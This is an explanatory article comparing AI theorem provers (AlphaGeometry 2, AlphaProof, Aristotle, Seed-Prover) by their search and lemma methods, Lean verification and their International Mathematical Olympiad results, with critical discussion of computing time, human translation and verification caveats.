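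DDAR works in a small language of geometric facts. For example, `coll a b c` means that A, B and C lie on one line, and `cong a b c d` means that AB and CD have equal length. The engine starts with the facts given in the problem and applies a fixed set of rules, adding each new fact to the collection, until the rules produce nothing more. It also tracks linear equations between angles and between distances, and derives their consequences. The result, called the deduction closure, contains everything that follows from the given facts under those rules. If the closure contains the goal, the system has its proof. If not, running the engine for longer won't help, and the figure needs another point.

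At each step of the search, the language model proposes a point and DDAR runs again on the enlarged figure. Along with the problem, the model receives three lists:

- facts that DDAR has already derived
- further facts that would follow if the goal were true
- other facts that hold numerically in an accurate diagram but that DDAR has not derived

AlphaGeometry 2's search trees can be shallow because it has to choose only the constructions, whereas AlphaProof has to choose every tactic in a proof. In the best setting for a single tree, AlphaGeometry 2 searched only four levels deep. It used a method called beam search, sampling 32 proposals at a time and keeping the 128 most promising attempts at each level.

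The full system runs several differently configured searches at once. One adds a single point per step, another lets the model add any number, and a third forces variety in the kind of construction. Some are narrow and deep, others wide and shallow. When an attempt fails, the system saves only the facts DDAR proved about the original figure, which remain true whatever points a search adds. It puts them in a database that all the searches share. Suppose one search adds a point F and uses it to prove that two of the original angles are equal. Another search can then use that equality without adding F. In AlphaProof, by contrast, information from one branch reaches the others mainly through further training of the network.

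The two systems also learn differently. Chervonyi and colleagues generated about 300 million theorems by drawing random figures, having DDAR derive every fact it could, and tracing each fact back to the premises it needed. If a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. The model learned from these artificial proofs. Reinforcement learning, which is central to AlphaProof, appears in the paper only as an idea for future work.

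AlphaGeometry 2 also doesn't use Lean, so no small, independent kernel checks its proofs, and a bug in DDAR could make it accept a false proof. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) raises this concern about the first AlphaGeometry. The paper presents a rival system, HAGeo, whose proofs an IMO gold medallist checked by hand.

### The proof of Problem 4

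Problem 4 starts with a triangle ABC in which AB < AC < BC. Its incentre I is the centre of the circle that touches all three sides. The other points are defined as follows:

- X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches that circle.
- Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches it.
- P is the second point where the line AI meets the circle through A, B and C.
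- K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB.

The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

Chervonyi and colleagues explain that midpoints and incentres don't usually combine well in arguments about angles, so a contestant would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on line BI so that ∠AEB is a right angle.

Triangles ABE and YBI are then similar, because each has a right angle (at E and at I) and BI cuts the angle at B in half. L is the midpoint of AB, the longest side of the right-angled triangle AEB, so it is equally far from A, B and E. This leads to a second pair of similar triangles, ALE and IPC.

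The engine then compares side lengths to show that triangle AKI is similar to BPY, and ALI to CPX. The line AI divides ∠KIL into two parts, and these similarities make the parts equal to the angles at Y and X in triangle XPY. The third angle of that triangle is ∠YPX, so ∠KIL and ∠YPX add up to 180°.

The search took 19 seconds once the problem was written in the system's own language. The first AlphaGeometry could not have attempted the problem, because its language could not express a sum of angles. The problem was not especially hard by olympiad standards, though. HAGeo, which chooses extra points by heuristics, later solved it within 20 seconds, and HAGeo's developers rated its difficulty 2.5 on a scale where the hardest problems in their collection score between 6 and 7.

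### AlphaGeometry 2 on past problems

Chervonyi and colleagues tested the system on all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Translating them produced 50 problems because some had to be split.

| System or contestant | Solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| DDAR alone | 16 |
| First AlphaGeometry | 27 |
| Average silver medallist | 33.9 |
| Average gold medallist | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 42 |

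It solved 84% of the problems. Six of the eight it missed couldn't be expressed in its language, for example because they involved inequalities.

Search accounts for much of the result. Of 26 geometry problems that require adding points to the diagram, the system solved two when the language model gave only its single most likely suggestion, with no tree search. It solved nine when the model gave 32 varied suggestions. The rest of the gain came from building on earlier suggestions and running several searches together.

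AlphaGeometry 2 still needed people to translate problems into its formal language, which Chervonyi and colleagues call a major weakness. An automatic translator built on Gemini translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express. The comparison with medallists is loose, since the students worked under exam conditions. AlphaGeometry 2 also attempted 30 of the hardest problems that experts had proposed for the IMO but that were never used there, and it solved 20.

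Later work suggests that the language model's contribution is easier to replace than the engine's. HAGeo's developers found that adding points at random was enough to solve 25 of 30 past problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry. InternGeometry, the language-model agent in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), solved 44 of the 50 problems in the larger set after training on only 13,000 examples.

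### Who marked the proofs

The team had agreed on two outside judges. Timothy Gowers is a Fields medallist and a former IMO gold medallist. Joseph Myers won IMO gold twice and chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. They applied the official marking rules and gave full marks to all three of AlphaProof's proofs, which Lean had already checked. Myers gave the geometry proof seven points.

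The evidence for the marks therefore goes beyond the company's own claim. They are still not an official IMO result, because the contest's coordinators did not mark the proofs and the system did not compete under the contest's rules.

### The objection about time

Buzzard asked on the forum whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, when contestants had four and a half hours for three. He added that students would also solve far more problems with that much time.

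Gowers made the same objection, although he had helped to award the marks. Scientific American quoted him as saying that human competitors would "undoubtedly have scored higher" if they had been given as much time per problem. But he added that the result was well beyond what automatic provers could do before, and that the solving times would probably come down.

Google DeepMind gave the times in its announcement, next to the limits for students. Hubert and colleagues later conceded that the computation took far longer than contestants were allowed, and listed the need for faster methods among the system's limitations.

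If the run had stopped at the contest's time limit, only the geometry proof would have been ready, and the total would have been 7 points, well short of a bronze medal. Elapsed time is an awkward measure for a computer because more chips can shorten it, but nothing published shows that AlphaProof could have finished within the limit on any hardware. The result shows that these methods could find the four proofs, but not that they could match a silver medallist within the exam's time limit.

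### The objection about translation

Gowers also noted as a qualification that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, though he thought the program had done the essential mathematics. Hubert and colleagues reply that they had consulted the judges beforehand, and that the judges cared more about whether the system could solve the formal problems than whether it could translate them under contest conditions. They also compare the translation into Lean with the translations that contestants receive in their own languages.

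The comparison with translation is limited because the Lean experts had to define what a strategy is for Problem 5, which a translator working from English into French wouldn't have to do. Chervonyi and colleagues, who worked at the same company, write that formalising a problem often means recasting it in another form and takes considerable problem-solving skill of its own.

In a side experiment, the team also ran its automatic translator on the problems while the experts translated them by hand. It correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so human translation probably added nothing to AlphaProof's 21 points. Human translation did remove the need to identify which automatic translations were correct, which mattered because the translator had often been wrong on past IMO problems.

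## How does Harmonic's Aristotle combine search with informal reasoning?

A year after AlphaProof's silver-level score, Harmonic announced that its prover, Aristotle, had found formal solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle searches through steps in Lean. The main difference is that a language model first drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and breaks it into smaller claims, so the search looks for several short proofs instead of one long one.

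Achim, Best and colleagues (2025), in *Aristotle*, divide the system into three parts:

- The proof search receives Lean code in which `sorry` marks the missing proofs, and tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof.
- The lemma system writes an informal proof, splits it into lemmas (smaller claims that lead up to the theorem) and states them in Lean.
- The geometry solver works on plane geometry problems outside Lean.

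The search and the lemma system work in a loop. The lemma system gives the search a file of unproved lemmas, and the search proves as many as it can. The lemma system then uses the record of successes and failures to write a better list. The geometry solver works separately.

### A search that merges duplicate states

Aristotle uses a single language model as both policy and value function. The version that attempted the olympiad had over 200 billion parameters, compared with 3 billion in AlphaProof's network.

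Each action in Aristotle's search is a piece of Lean code that may contain several tactics interspersed with comments in ordinary language, whereas AlphaProof chooses one tactic at a time. The model reads the current proof state, the earlier actions that led to it, and an informal proof if one is available. Achim and colleagues found that the history helps the model avoid going in circles and follow a few coherent strategies, even though the proof state already contains everything Lean needs.

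When an action leaves several goals, the search normally makes a separate state for each, but it keeps goals together if they share a blank. For example, to prove that some number is greater than 3 and divides 20, a Lean user can leave the number blank and fill it in later. Filling in 6 would make the first goal true but the second false, so the search can't handle the two separately.

Different actions can also lead to the same state. Suppose a theorem assumes "a and b" and also "c and d". A proof can split these assumptions in either order and end up with the same facts. A tree would hold two copies of the resulting state, and the search might work on both. Aristotle merges them if their goals, known facts and variable names all match, which turns the tree into a graph. Anything found by exploring the merged state then applies to both routes. Aristotle also merges actions that change the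 state in equivalent ways.

Merging states can add work after each round, because a tree search updates only the states along one path, while a graph search may in the worst case have to update every state it has found. Achim and colleagues say this did not slow them down in practice. A graph can also contain loops, in which one goal reduces to a second and the second reduces back to the first. A proof with such a loop would be circular, so a finished proof must be a part of the graph without loops.

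### Hidden reasoning and visible comments

Before each action, the model writes a chain of thought of varying length. This informal reasoning does not enter the Lean code, and the model cannot see it at later steps. The comments partly make up for that, because they stay in the history the model reads.

Early in training, Harmonic forced the model to write comments. Later, the model kept writing them almost everywhere with reinforcement learning alone. Achim and colleagues take this as confirmation that informal reasoning improves the search. The evidence is indirect, since a behavior can survive training if it does little harm, and they report no comparison with a model trained without comments.

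Aristotle's search algorithm compares actions by their scores. The model can also compare several approaches in its chain of thought before it proposes anything.

### The most promising action, then the hardest subgoal

As in AlphaProof, the search scores each action by its estimated promise plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus also favours actions that the policy often proposes, which Harmonic measures by sampling. If four of ten samples are differently worded versions of one step, that step gets a weight of 0.4. Using the model's own probability for each wording instead would penalise steps that can be written in many ways.

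After choosing an action, the search decides which of the resulting subgoals to work on by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each one's score and taking the lowest result. Achim and colleagues don't publish the exact formula, but invented numbers can illustrate the principle.

| | Estimate | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| Action B | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.70 |
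| First subgoal of B | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Second subgoal of B | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The search picks action B and then its second subgoal. That subgoal's estimate is slightly better than the first's but less certain, so it may be the harder one. The search adjusts for uncertainty in opposite directions when choosing actions and subgoals because proofs have an AND–OR structure, in which only one action has to succeed but all of its subgoals do. AlphaProof also favours the hardest subgoal, though only slightly.

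### Trying the negation

In any state with a single goal, the search can also try to prove the negation of that goal. Otherwise, it could spend a great deal of effort on a false subgoal, because failed attempts at a proof don't show that no proof exists. For example, if a tactic has produced the goal 2 + x = 5 for an arbitrary number x, the search can refute it by setting x to 0 and then abandon that branch.

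Aristotle's search can divide its effort between proving and disproving each goal, whereas each attempt in AlphaProof's training was randomly assigned at the start to either prove or disprove the whole statement.

The policy learns from the nontrivial proofs that the search finds. The value function learns from the proved states in those proofs and from nearby states that the search disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. Harmonic also presents the proof of a subgoal as if the subgoal had been the main theorem, so one long proof yields many shorter training examples.

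### From an informal proof to a list of lemmas

The search can solve many olympiad problems by itself. For harder ones, it works inside the lemma loop:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. The model reorganises the proof as a sequence of lemmas that build on one another, each with a very short proof.
3. The model states each lemma in Lean.
4. Lean checks the statements, and the model corrects those that produce errors.
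5. The search tries to prove the lemmas first and then the theorem, using the lemmas it has proved.
6. If the theorem is still unproved, the model receives the list with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved ones, adds new ones and returns to step 3.

The informal proof usually has gaps, and some of the Lean statements are still mistranslated after step 4. A mistranslated lemma either can't be proved or is true but different from the one intended. These mistakes waste effort but don't make the result incorrect, because the final proof must still establish the original theorem.

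In step 6, the model is instructed to consider whether an attempt failed because the strategy is unworkable or because the strategy is sound but its lemmas are still too large for the search.

Sometimes the loop proves useful lemmas but not the theorem. Lau (2026), in *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gave a later, public version of Aristotle a famously hard problem from the 2009 IMO. A grasshopper makes n jumps to the right, all of different lengths, and n − 1 points are forbidden, none of which is the final landing point. The task is to prove that some order of the jumps avoids every forbidden point.

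After about eight hours, Aristotle returned four proved lemmas and a main theorem that still contained `sorry`. It planned to take the order in which the permitted landing points have the largest sum. If that order lands on a forbidden point, swapping the jumps before and after it moves only that landing point. The new landing point must also be forbidden, or the new order would have a larger sum. Aristotle proved this much but lacked a way to count the forbidden points that such swaps produce and show that there are at least n, one more than the problem allows. This is one way the method can fail, but one problem isn't enough to tell how common such failures are.

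### Problem 4 of 2025

A proper divisor of a number is any divisor except the number itself. Problem 4 concerns an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers, each with at least three proper divisors. Every term after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. The task is to find all possible first terms.

Starting from 6 works, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the sequence stays at 6. Starting from 12 fails, because 6 + 4 + 3 = 13, which has only one proper divisor. Starting from 72 gives 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and the sequence then stays at 78.

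People first translated the problem into Lean. For problems of this kind, a language model with basic programming tools then proposed answers. The correct answer is every number of the form 6 × 12ᵏ × m, where k is zero or more and m is not divisible by 2 or 5.

According to Achim and colleagues, there is essentially one way to prove this, and Aristotle's proof uses much the same logic as a typical human one. The argument depends on what kind of number the current term is.

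| Current term a | Next term | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not a multiple of 6 | Smaller than a, and again not a multiple of 6 | The terms would have to fall forever, which is impossible |
| A multiple of 12 | 13a/12 | The sequence grows |
| A multiple of 30 but not of 4 | 31a/30, which is odd | The first row applies next, so this is impossible too |
| Any other multiple of 6 | a | The sequence stays constant |

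In step 1, one of Aristotle's informal proofs contained a mistake about falling sequences. It argued that the next term was smaller, so the sequence became strictly decreasing, so it must eventually become constant. But one fall doesn't guarantee another, and a sequence that falls at every step can never become constant. The proof had used "decreasing" variously to mean falling once, never rising, or falling at every step.

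A Lean statement has to specify which terms it compares, so a finished proof could not contain this confusion. The argument also needs a reason why each decrease leads to another. If a term a is odd, its divisors are odd, and the sum of three odd numbers is odd. That sum is at most a/3 + a/5 + a/7, or about 0.68a, so the next term is smaller and also odd. For example, 105 leads to 35 + 21 + 15 = 71, which is prime, so the sequence cannot continue.

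While formalising the draft, Aristotle fixed this error and some related ones but kept the main ideas. Comments in the finished Lean proof explain the corrected argument in words. Harmonic selected this example, so it shows how the loop can correct an informal proof, but not how often it does.

The system can also introduce ideas that the problem doesn't mention. Problem 5 is about a two-player game whose outcome depends on a number λ. Aristotle defined the function f(k) = k√2/(2k − 1) and proved that it approaches 1/√2, the value of λ at which the advantage switches from one player to the other. It first proved another lemma for this problem with calculus, then replaced that proof with a more direct one.

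### Training on its own attempts

Aristotle can keep training while it works on a problem. It first attempts the theorem and the many lemmas that the loop has produced. If the theorem remains unsolved, Aristotle retrains its model on records of those attempts, called search traces, and uses the retrained model in the next round.

Aristotle's test-time training differs from AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning in its practice problems. AlphaProof trains on variants of the target, while Aristotle trains on the target and on lemmas from plans for proving it. A lemma that Aristotle proves can become part of the final proof as well as serving as practice, whereas proving a variant usually gives AlphaProof only practice.

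Many copies of the lemma loop run in parallel, each with its own informal proofs. Through training, a technique that worked on a lemma in one copy can help with lemmas in another. Achim and colleagues also found training useful for unfamiliar definitions, for which Mathlib has only a few basic facts. The model learns from its first attempts how to combine those facts into longer arguments.

Achim and colleagues report that, before the olympiad, the model retrained in this way solved difficult problems that the original model had not solved with the same search budget. This comparison is fairer than the one in AlphaProof's main results, where the budget increased when the method changed. But Achim and colleagues don't say how many problems they tested, or whether the budget included the compute used for retraining.

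### Yuclid, the geometry engine

Aristotle's geometry solver follows the design of AlphaGeometry, pairing a deduction engine called Yuclid with a trained model that proposes extra points. In *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0*, Harmonic credits Yuclid and a companion program, Newclid, with solving Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO.

Yuclid is up to 500 times faster than the engine in the first AlphaGeometry, according to Harmonic. It first checks which rules hold numerically in an accurate diagram, so it doesn't spend time on rules that can't apply. It also saves unfinished algebra and resumes it when it has new facts. On a standard set of 30 olympiad problems, Yuclid solved 17 without adding points to the diagrams and ran out of deductions on the other 13. The whole set took about 0.4 seconds on one processor core, not counting the time to prepare the diagrams.

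The engine also tracks equations between squared lengths, which lets it use the rule that AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC². If C is the same point as A, the rule becomes Pythagoras' theorem for triangle BAD.

### Five problems out of six

Aristotle proved Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 in Lean, and its geometry solver proved Problem 2. Aristotle did not solve Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. Five perfect solutions would earn 35 points, the gold threshold that year.

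Myers (2025) pointed out in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five problems outside geometry asked for an answer. The published Lean statements already contained the answers, so Lean users asked where they came from. Harmonic's chief executive replied in Meiburg's *Harmonic: IMO Livestream* (2025), a discussion on the Lean users' forum, that a separate system had proposed them. The prover received the final answers but none of the reasoning behind them. The chief executive declined to explain how the separate system worked, so outsiders can't tell how it chose the right answers.

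Harmonic discloses little about the resources it used. Achim and colleagues give the size of the model and say that they ran many copies of the lemma loop in parallel, each for several iterations. Checking the steps also took a lot of hardware, and *Running Lean at Scale* describes a service that Harmonic built to spread Lean's work beyond a single machine. But Achim and colleagues give no running time, number of chips or cost for the olympiad run. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked on the forum how long the process had taken, and nobody answered her there. The contest took place in mid-July and Harmonic announced its result on 28 July, so the run could have taken up to about two weeks. Nobody outside the company can say whether Aristotle would have finished within the time that students had.

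Harmonic states in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that the proofs "did not require human checking" because Lean had verified them. It doesn't claim that olympiad officials graded them. By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that IMO coordinators had graded its ordinary-language solutions. ByteDance Seed (2025), the AI research team of the Chinese company ByteDance, reported an IMO-certified score for its own Lean prover. Official grading would not have settled the questions about time and computing. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the IMO's president said that the organisation could not validate the developers' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped.

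Lean users examined the proofs Harmonic published and found that the proof of Problem 3 and both proofs of Problem 4 relied on `native_decide`. This tactic compiles a question into an ordinary program, runs it and accepts the result as an additional axiom. The kernel never checks the calculation, so anyone who accepts the proof must also trust Lean's compiler. Joseph Myers argued on the forum that such a proof needs human review and therefore counts as an informal solution. He also called geometry proofs informal if they depend on reading facts from a diagram.

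The calculations were simple. Meiburg, who had worked on Aristotle, reported that the only one in Problem 3 confirmed that 8 has three factors of 2. Kim Morrison, another participant, reviewed every use of `native_decide` and found them all correct, though two relied on the default values that Lean substitutes after an error. The mathematics is therefore not in serious doubt, but the company's claim that Lean verifies every solution "down to foundational axioms" was too strong for these proofs. Harmonic's chief executive replied that the company could switch the tactic off with little loss of performance.

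## How does ByteDance's Seed-Prover work without a search tree over single steps?

AlphaProof and Aristotle both build a proof one step at a time, using a search algorithm to select which unfinished state to work on next. Seed-Prover, which ByteDance's AI research team presented in July 2025, writes Lean proofs without such an algorithm. Its language model reasons at length in ordinary language and then writes a complete proof, a method known as whole-proof generation. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again using the error messages.

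Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, argue that checking with Lean after every step is too fine-grained to allow high-level reasoning. In whole-proof generation, Lean checks the proof only after the model has written all of it, and one wrong line can invalidate a proof of a thousand lines. Seed-Prover reduces that risk by dividing every proof into lemmas.

### A proof in separable pieces

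The model has to state and prove its lemmas before it starts on the main theorem. An invented example shows the format:

```
lemma step1 (a b : ℝ) : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by
  exact sq_nonneg (a - b)

theorem target (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [step1 a b]
```

The lemma, `step1`, is that a square is never negative, and the theorem follows by multiplying out (a − b)². Lean can compile each lemma separately, so the system can always identify the sound parts of a failed proof. If Lean rejected the last line here, `step1` would still be a proved fact that other attempts could use.

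For each hard problem, Seed-Prover keeps a pool of lemmas from all its attempts. The pool records every lemma's statement and proof, how hard it was to prove, and which other lemmas it depends on. The system can look up lemmas relevant to a new attempt or pick out the hardest ones.

The model learned to work this way through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise, and a penalty for not writing lemmas first. Unlike AlphaProof's reward, this one doesn't favour short proofs. ByteDance left out problems that the model already solved more than a quarter of the time, and replaced those that were too hard with easier variants.

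The training prompts also contained a random mixture of extra material, such as hints, lemmas already proved, failed attempts and Lean's error messages. This taught the model to use material from earlier attempts, an ability that all three of Seed-Prover's settings rely on.

### The light setting: revising a draft

In its light setting, Seed-Prover makes 8 to 16 attempts at a problem and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times. Before each revision, the model receives Lean's error messages and its own summary of what it has tried. This produces 64 to 256 drafts in an hour or two.

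Some revisions only repair Lean syntax, while others change the plan of the proof, sometimes completely. Chen, Gu and colleagues report that the light setting solved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, and that solving it without revision took 8,192 separate attempts. That is at least 32 times as many drafts as the light setting used, though the saving in computation is probably smaller because the model has to process a longer prompt for each revision.

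### The medium setting: working on the lemmas that failed

The medium setting adds a second loop inside the first. Suppose a draft depends on lemmas A, B and C, and Lean accepts only A and C. The inner loop treats B as a separate problem and makes eight attempts at it, with up to eight revisions each. If it proves B, the outer loop adds the result to its prompt and continues revising the main proof.

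This can take hours to days and produce proofs of more than 1,000 lines. The problems it solved include Problem 1 of 2024, which is about sums of rounded-down multiples and took AlphaProof two to three days to prove.

### The heavy setting: exploring around the problem

Both of these settings depend on the model having a workable plan. The heavy setting is for problems where it has none. A part of the system called the proposer writes conjectures, which are statements about the problem that might be true and useful, without committing to any approach. It writes 10 to 50 at a time, and by default the search starts with 5,000.

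Chen, Gu and colleagues give the example of a problem about an unknown function, where a solver might ask whether the function is periodic or ever takes the same value twice. In Problem 6 of 2024, a useful first fact is that every function that obeys the problem's rule takes each value at most once. But a guess that every such function always rises or always falls would be wrong, because 2⌊x⌋ − x obeys the rule and goes from 0 to −½ to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ to 1.

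Seed-Prover uses its light setting to try to prove or disprove every conjecture. At 64 drafts each, 5,000 conjectures could take up to 320,000 drafts. Proved conjectures move to the lemma pool, and the proposer uses them to suggest more. When the system can't prove a conjecture, it also proposes new ones that might help with it (ByteDance Seed, 2025).

After several days the pool may hold thousands of lemmas, too many for one prompt. The system discards those that are irrelevant or have very short proofs, ranks the rest, and passes a few hundred to the medium setting for a final attempt at the theorem.

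Aristotle's lemma loop starts from an informal proof of the whole theorem. Seed-Prover's heavy setting doesn't need one, so it can in principle solve problems that the model can't solve in ordinary language.

### Where the search remains

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes provers of this generation as "sometimes replacing explicit search with model-internal reasoning". Seed-Prover does this for individual steps. The model chooses its tactics as it writes, and any alternatives it considers stay in its chain of thought, where no outside program scores them. Seed-Prover still searches explicitly over larger units.

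| What the system generates | What decides how it continues |
|---|---|
| Drafts of a complete proof | Lean's error messages and the model's summary of earlier attempts |
| Lemmas within a draft | Lean's verdict on each lemma, with extra attempts for those that failed |
| Conjectures about the problem | A proof or disproof in Lean, then a ranking of the proved ones |

None of these mechanisms estimates how far an unfinished proof is from completion, as AlphaProof's value function did. (VAPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that ByteDance used, does train a value model, but none of the three settings uses it after training.) The medium setting counts any newly proved lemma as progress. Lean has checked each of these lemmas, but a true lemma can still be useless for proving the theorem.

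The heavy setting's ranking comes closest to a value function. It scores a lemma by how often attempts to prove it succeeded, how long its proof is, and how relevant another language model rates it. The ranking favours lemmas that Seed-Prover rarely managed to prove, which Chen, Gu and colleagues found were often the crucial ones. This differs from a value function, which favours states from which success looks likely. An easy lemma adds little, presumably because the model could prove it again whenever needed.

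### Seed-Geometry

ByteDance handles geometry with a separate program, Seed-Geometry, which pairs a language model with a deduction engine as AlphaGeometry 2 does. Rewriting the engine in C++ made it about 100 times faster than the Python engine in TongGeometry, Seed-Geometry's predecessor. In just over a week, the new engine generated 230 million practice problems that require adding extra points to the figure.

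The search here does go step by step, using a beam search like AlphaGeometry 2's. The results were much worse when the team had the model write all its additions to the figure at once.

The team also trained a value model to estimate how many additions were still needed, then dropped it because its errors could make an extensive search perform worse. The beam search instead keeps the additions to which the language model assigns the highest probability. ByteDance trained the language model on figures and the extra points that had proved useful in them. Its input never includes the goal, so it suggests points that tend to help in figures of that kind, and only the engine checks whether the goal follows. AlphaGeometry 2's model, by contrast, receives a list of facts that would hold if the goal were true.

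Seed-Geometry solved 43 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, one more than AlphaGeometry 2. Chen, Gu and colleagues also compared the two on 39 harder problems from the IMO shortlists, the lists of candidate problems for each year's contest. Seed-Geometry solved 22 and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19.

The second comparison is less favourable to Seed-Geometry than it looks, because AlphaGeometry 2 never attempted 10 of the 39 problems and Seed-Geometry solved at least three of those. On the 29 problems that both systems tried, Seed-Geometry solved at most 19, no more than AlphaGeometry 2. The results suggest that the two systems perform about equally well, although Seed-Geometry has no value model and does not show its language model the goal.

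### Benchmark results in July 2025

ByteDance's own tests gave the following results for the Lean prover. All of them date from July 2025.

| Test | Setting | Solved | Best earlier result cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past IMO problems | Up to heavy | 121 of 155 (78.1%) | – |
| MiniF2F test set (school competitions) | Medium | 99.6% | 92.2% |
| PutnamBench (undergraduate competition) | Medium | 331 of 657 | 86 of 657 |
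| CombiBench (combinatorics) | Medium | 30 of 100 (30.0%) | 10 of 100 |
| MiniCTX-v2 (recent Lean projects) | Light | 81.8% | 44.3% |

On PutnamBench, the light setting solved 201 problems, and the medium setting, which adds the inner loop, raised the total by 130. A later ByteDance paper puts the extra computation at about 18 days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem.

Combinatorics was again the weak subject. Seed-Prover solved 72 of 85 past IMO problems in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. That 50% is well above AlphaProof's 20.3%, but the two systems were tested on different problems. Most of Seed-Prover's came from collections that Lean users had already formalised, which may favour problems that are easy to state in Lean.

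The CombiBench score is also less certain than the table suggests. The later paper reports a score of 39% for the same system in the same setting without explaining the change, and warns that many of the benchmark's formal statements have serious errors.

### The 2025 olympiad

ByteDance took part in the 2025 IMO by official invitation. People translated the problems into Lean, and another ByteDance language model, Seed1.6-Thinking, supplied candidate answers for problems that asked for one. Proofs were due by 18 July. The table combines information from the paper and ByteDance Seed's announcement.

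| Problem | How Seed-Prover solved it | Search time | Official points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy setting, after the deadline | 4 further days | 2 |
| 2 | Seed-Geometry | 2 seconds | 7 |
| 3 | Heavy setting | 3 days | 7 |
| 4 | Heavy setting | 3 days | 7 |
| 5 | Medium setting | 1 day | 7 |
| 6 | Unsolved | – | 0 |

The system proved four problems in time and earned 30 points, a silver-medal score. ByteDance confirmed the total with the IMO committee before publishing it. The fifth proof, which runs to 4,000 lines, came too late to count. According to the paper's abstract, the team used its systems to take part in the IMO and fully proved five of the six problems. The distinction between the four official solutions and the late one appears only later, in the results.

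The two points for Problem 1 are unusual for a formal prover. The problem asks how many of n lines covering a triangular grid of points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. During the contest, Seed-Prover found a construction showing that these numbers are possible, but it did not prove that no others are.

A few weeks earlier, Myers (2025) had noted that formal attempts are easier to mark if the only possible scores are 0 and 7. Lean can't give partial credit for an incomplete proof, so people had to decide it here. Their decision didn't affect the medal, because the four complete proofs were worth 28 points, exactly the silver threshold.

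### Giving the model tools

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor ByteDance presented in December 2025 as an agentic prover. The earlier model wrote a whole draft before getting feedback from Lean, while the new one can call tools as it works on the proof. It can check a single lemma in Lean, search Mathlib for a theorem by meaning, or test an idea numerically in Python. Each accepted lemma stays in the model's working text, so later steps can use it without writing it out again. One attempt allows up to 28 tool calls.

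Reinforcement learning taught the model when to call its tools. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10. It also learned to adjust its calls to the type of problem. It searched Mathlib about ten times per attempt on graduate-level algebra problems, which depend heavily on existing theorems, but only once or twice on Putnam problems.

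This model alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems with eight attempts and up to eight restarts each, compared with 331 for the older system's medium setting. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that the new runs used about 0.4 GPU-days per problem, roughly a forty-fifth of what the older system used.

### A tree of lemmas

For harder problems, the agentic prover works with two other models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and the other, the sketch model, turns that proof into a Lean outline in which the main theorem follows from lemmas that still contain `sorry`. The agentic prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch model revises the outline. If it can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system writes an informal proof of that lemma and splits it into smaller lemmas in the same way.

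This is again a search tree with the same AND–OR structure as AlphaProof's, but each node is a whole lemma, and outlines take the place of tactics. The tree goes only four levels deep, after which the system can start again with the lemmas it has proved and search four more levels.

ByteDance also used a substitute for the value function to train the sketch model. A good outline should contain only true lemmas, and even its hardest lemma should be easier than the original theorem. Lean can't measure difficulty, so ByteDance used a "semantic value model", a language model that reasons about an outline before scoring it. An outline earned a reward of 1 if it had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure and its quality score was at least 0.7. Otherwise the reward was −1. If the informal prover found any lemma false, the outline failed automatically.

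### Results for Seed-Prover 1.5

| Test | Seed-Prover, medium | Seed-Prover 1.5, full system |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 50.4% | 87.9% |
| FATE-H (graduate-level algebra) | 35% | 80% |
| FATE-X (doctoral level and beyond) | 9% | 33% |
| CombiBench | 39% | 48% |
| H20-days per problem | 18 | 10 |

The paper also compares its PutnamBench result with AlphaProof's 56.1%, which it describes as covering the full benchmark. Hubert and colleagues measured the 56.1% on 189 problems, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

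Seed-Prover 1.5 proved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO within 16.5 hours. ByteDance counts this as 35 points, the gold threshold, but the score is unofficial. The team says in its paper that leakage into the training data was impossible. This is doubtful for the IMO, since solutions, including ByteDance's own Lean proofs, had been public for five months. The 2025 Putnam is a better test because it took place in the same month as the paper's release. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems within nine hours, using up to 40 H20-days of computation per problem. The team says none of these proofs used `native_decide`.

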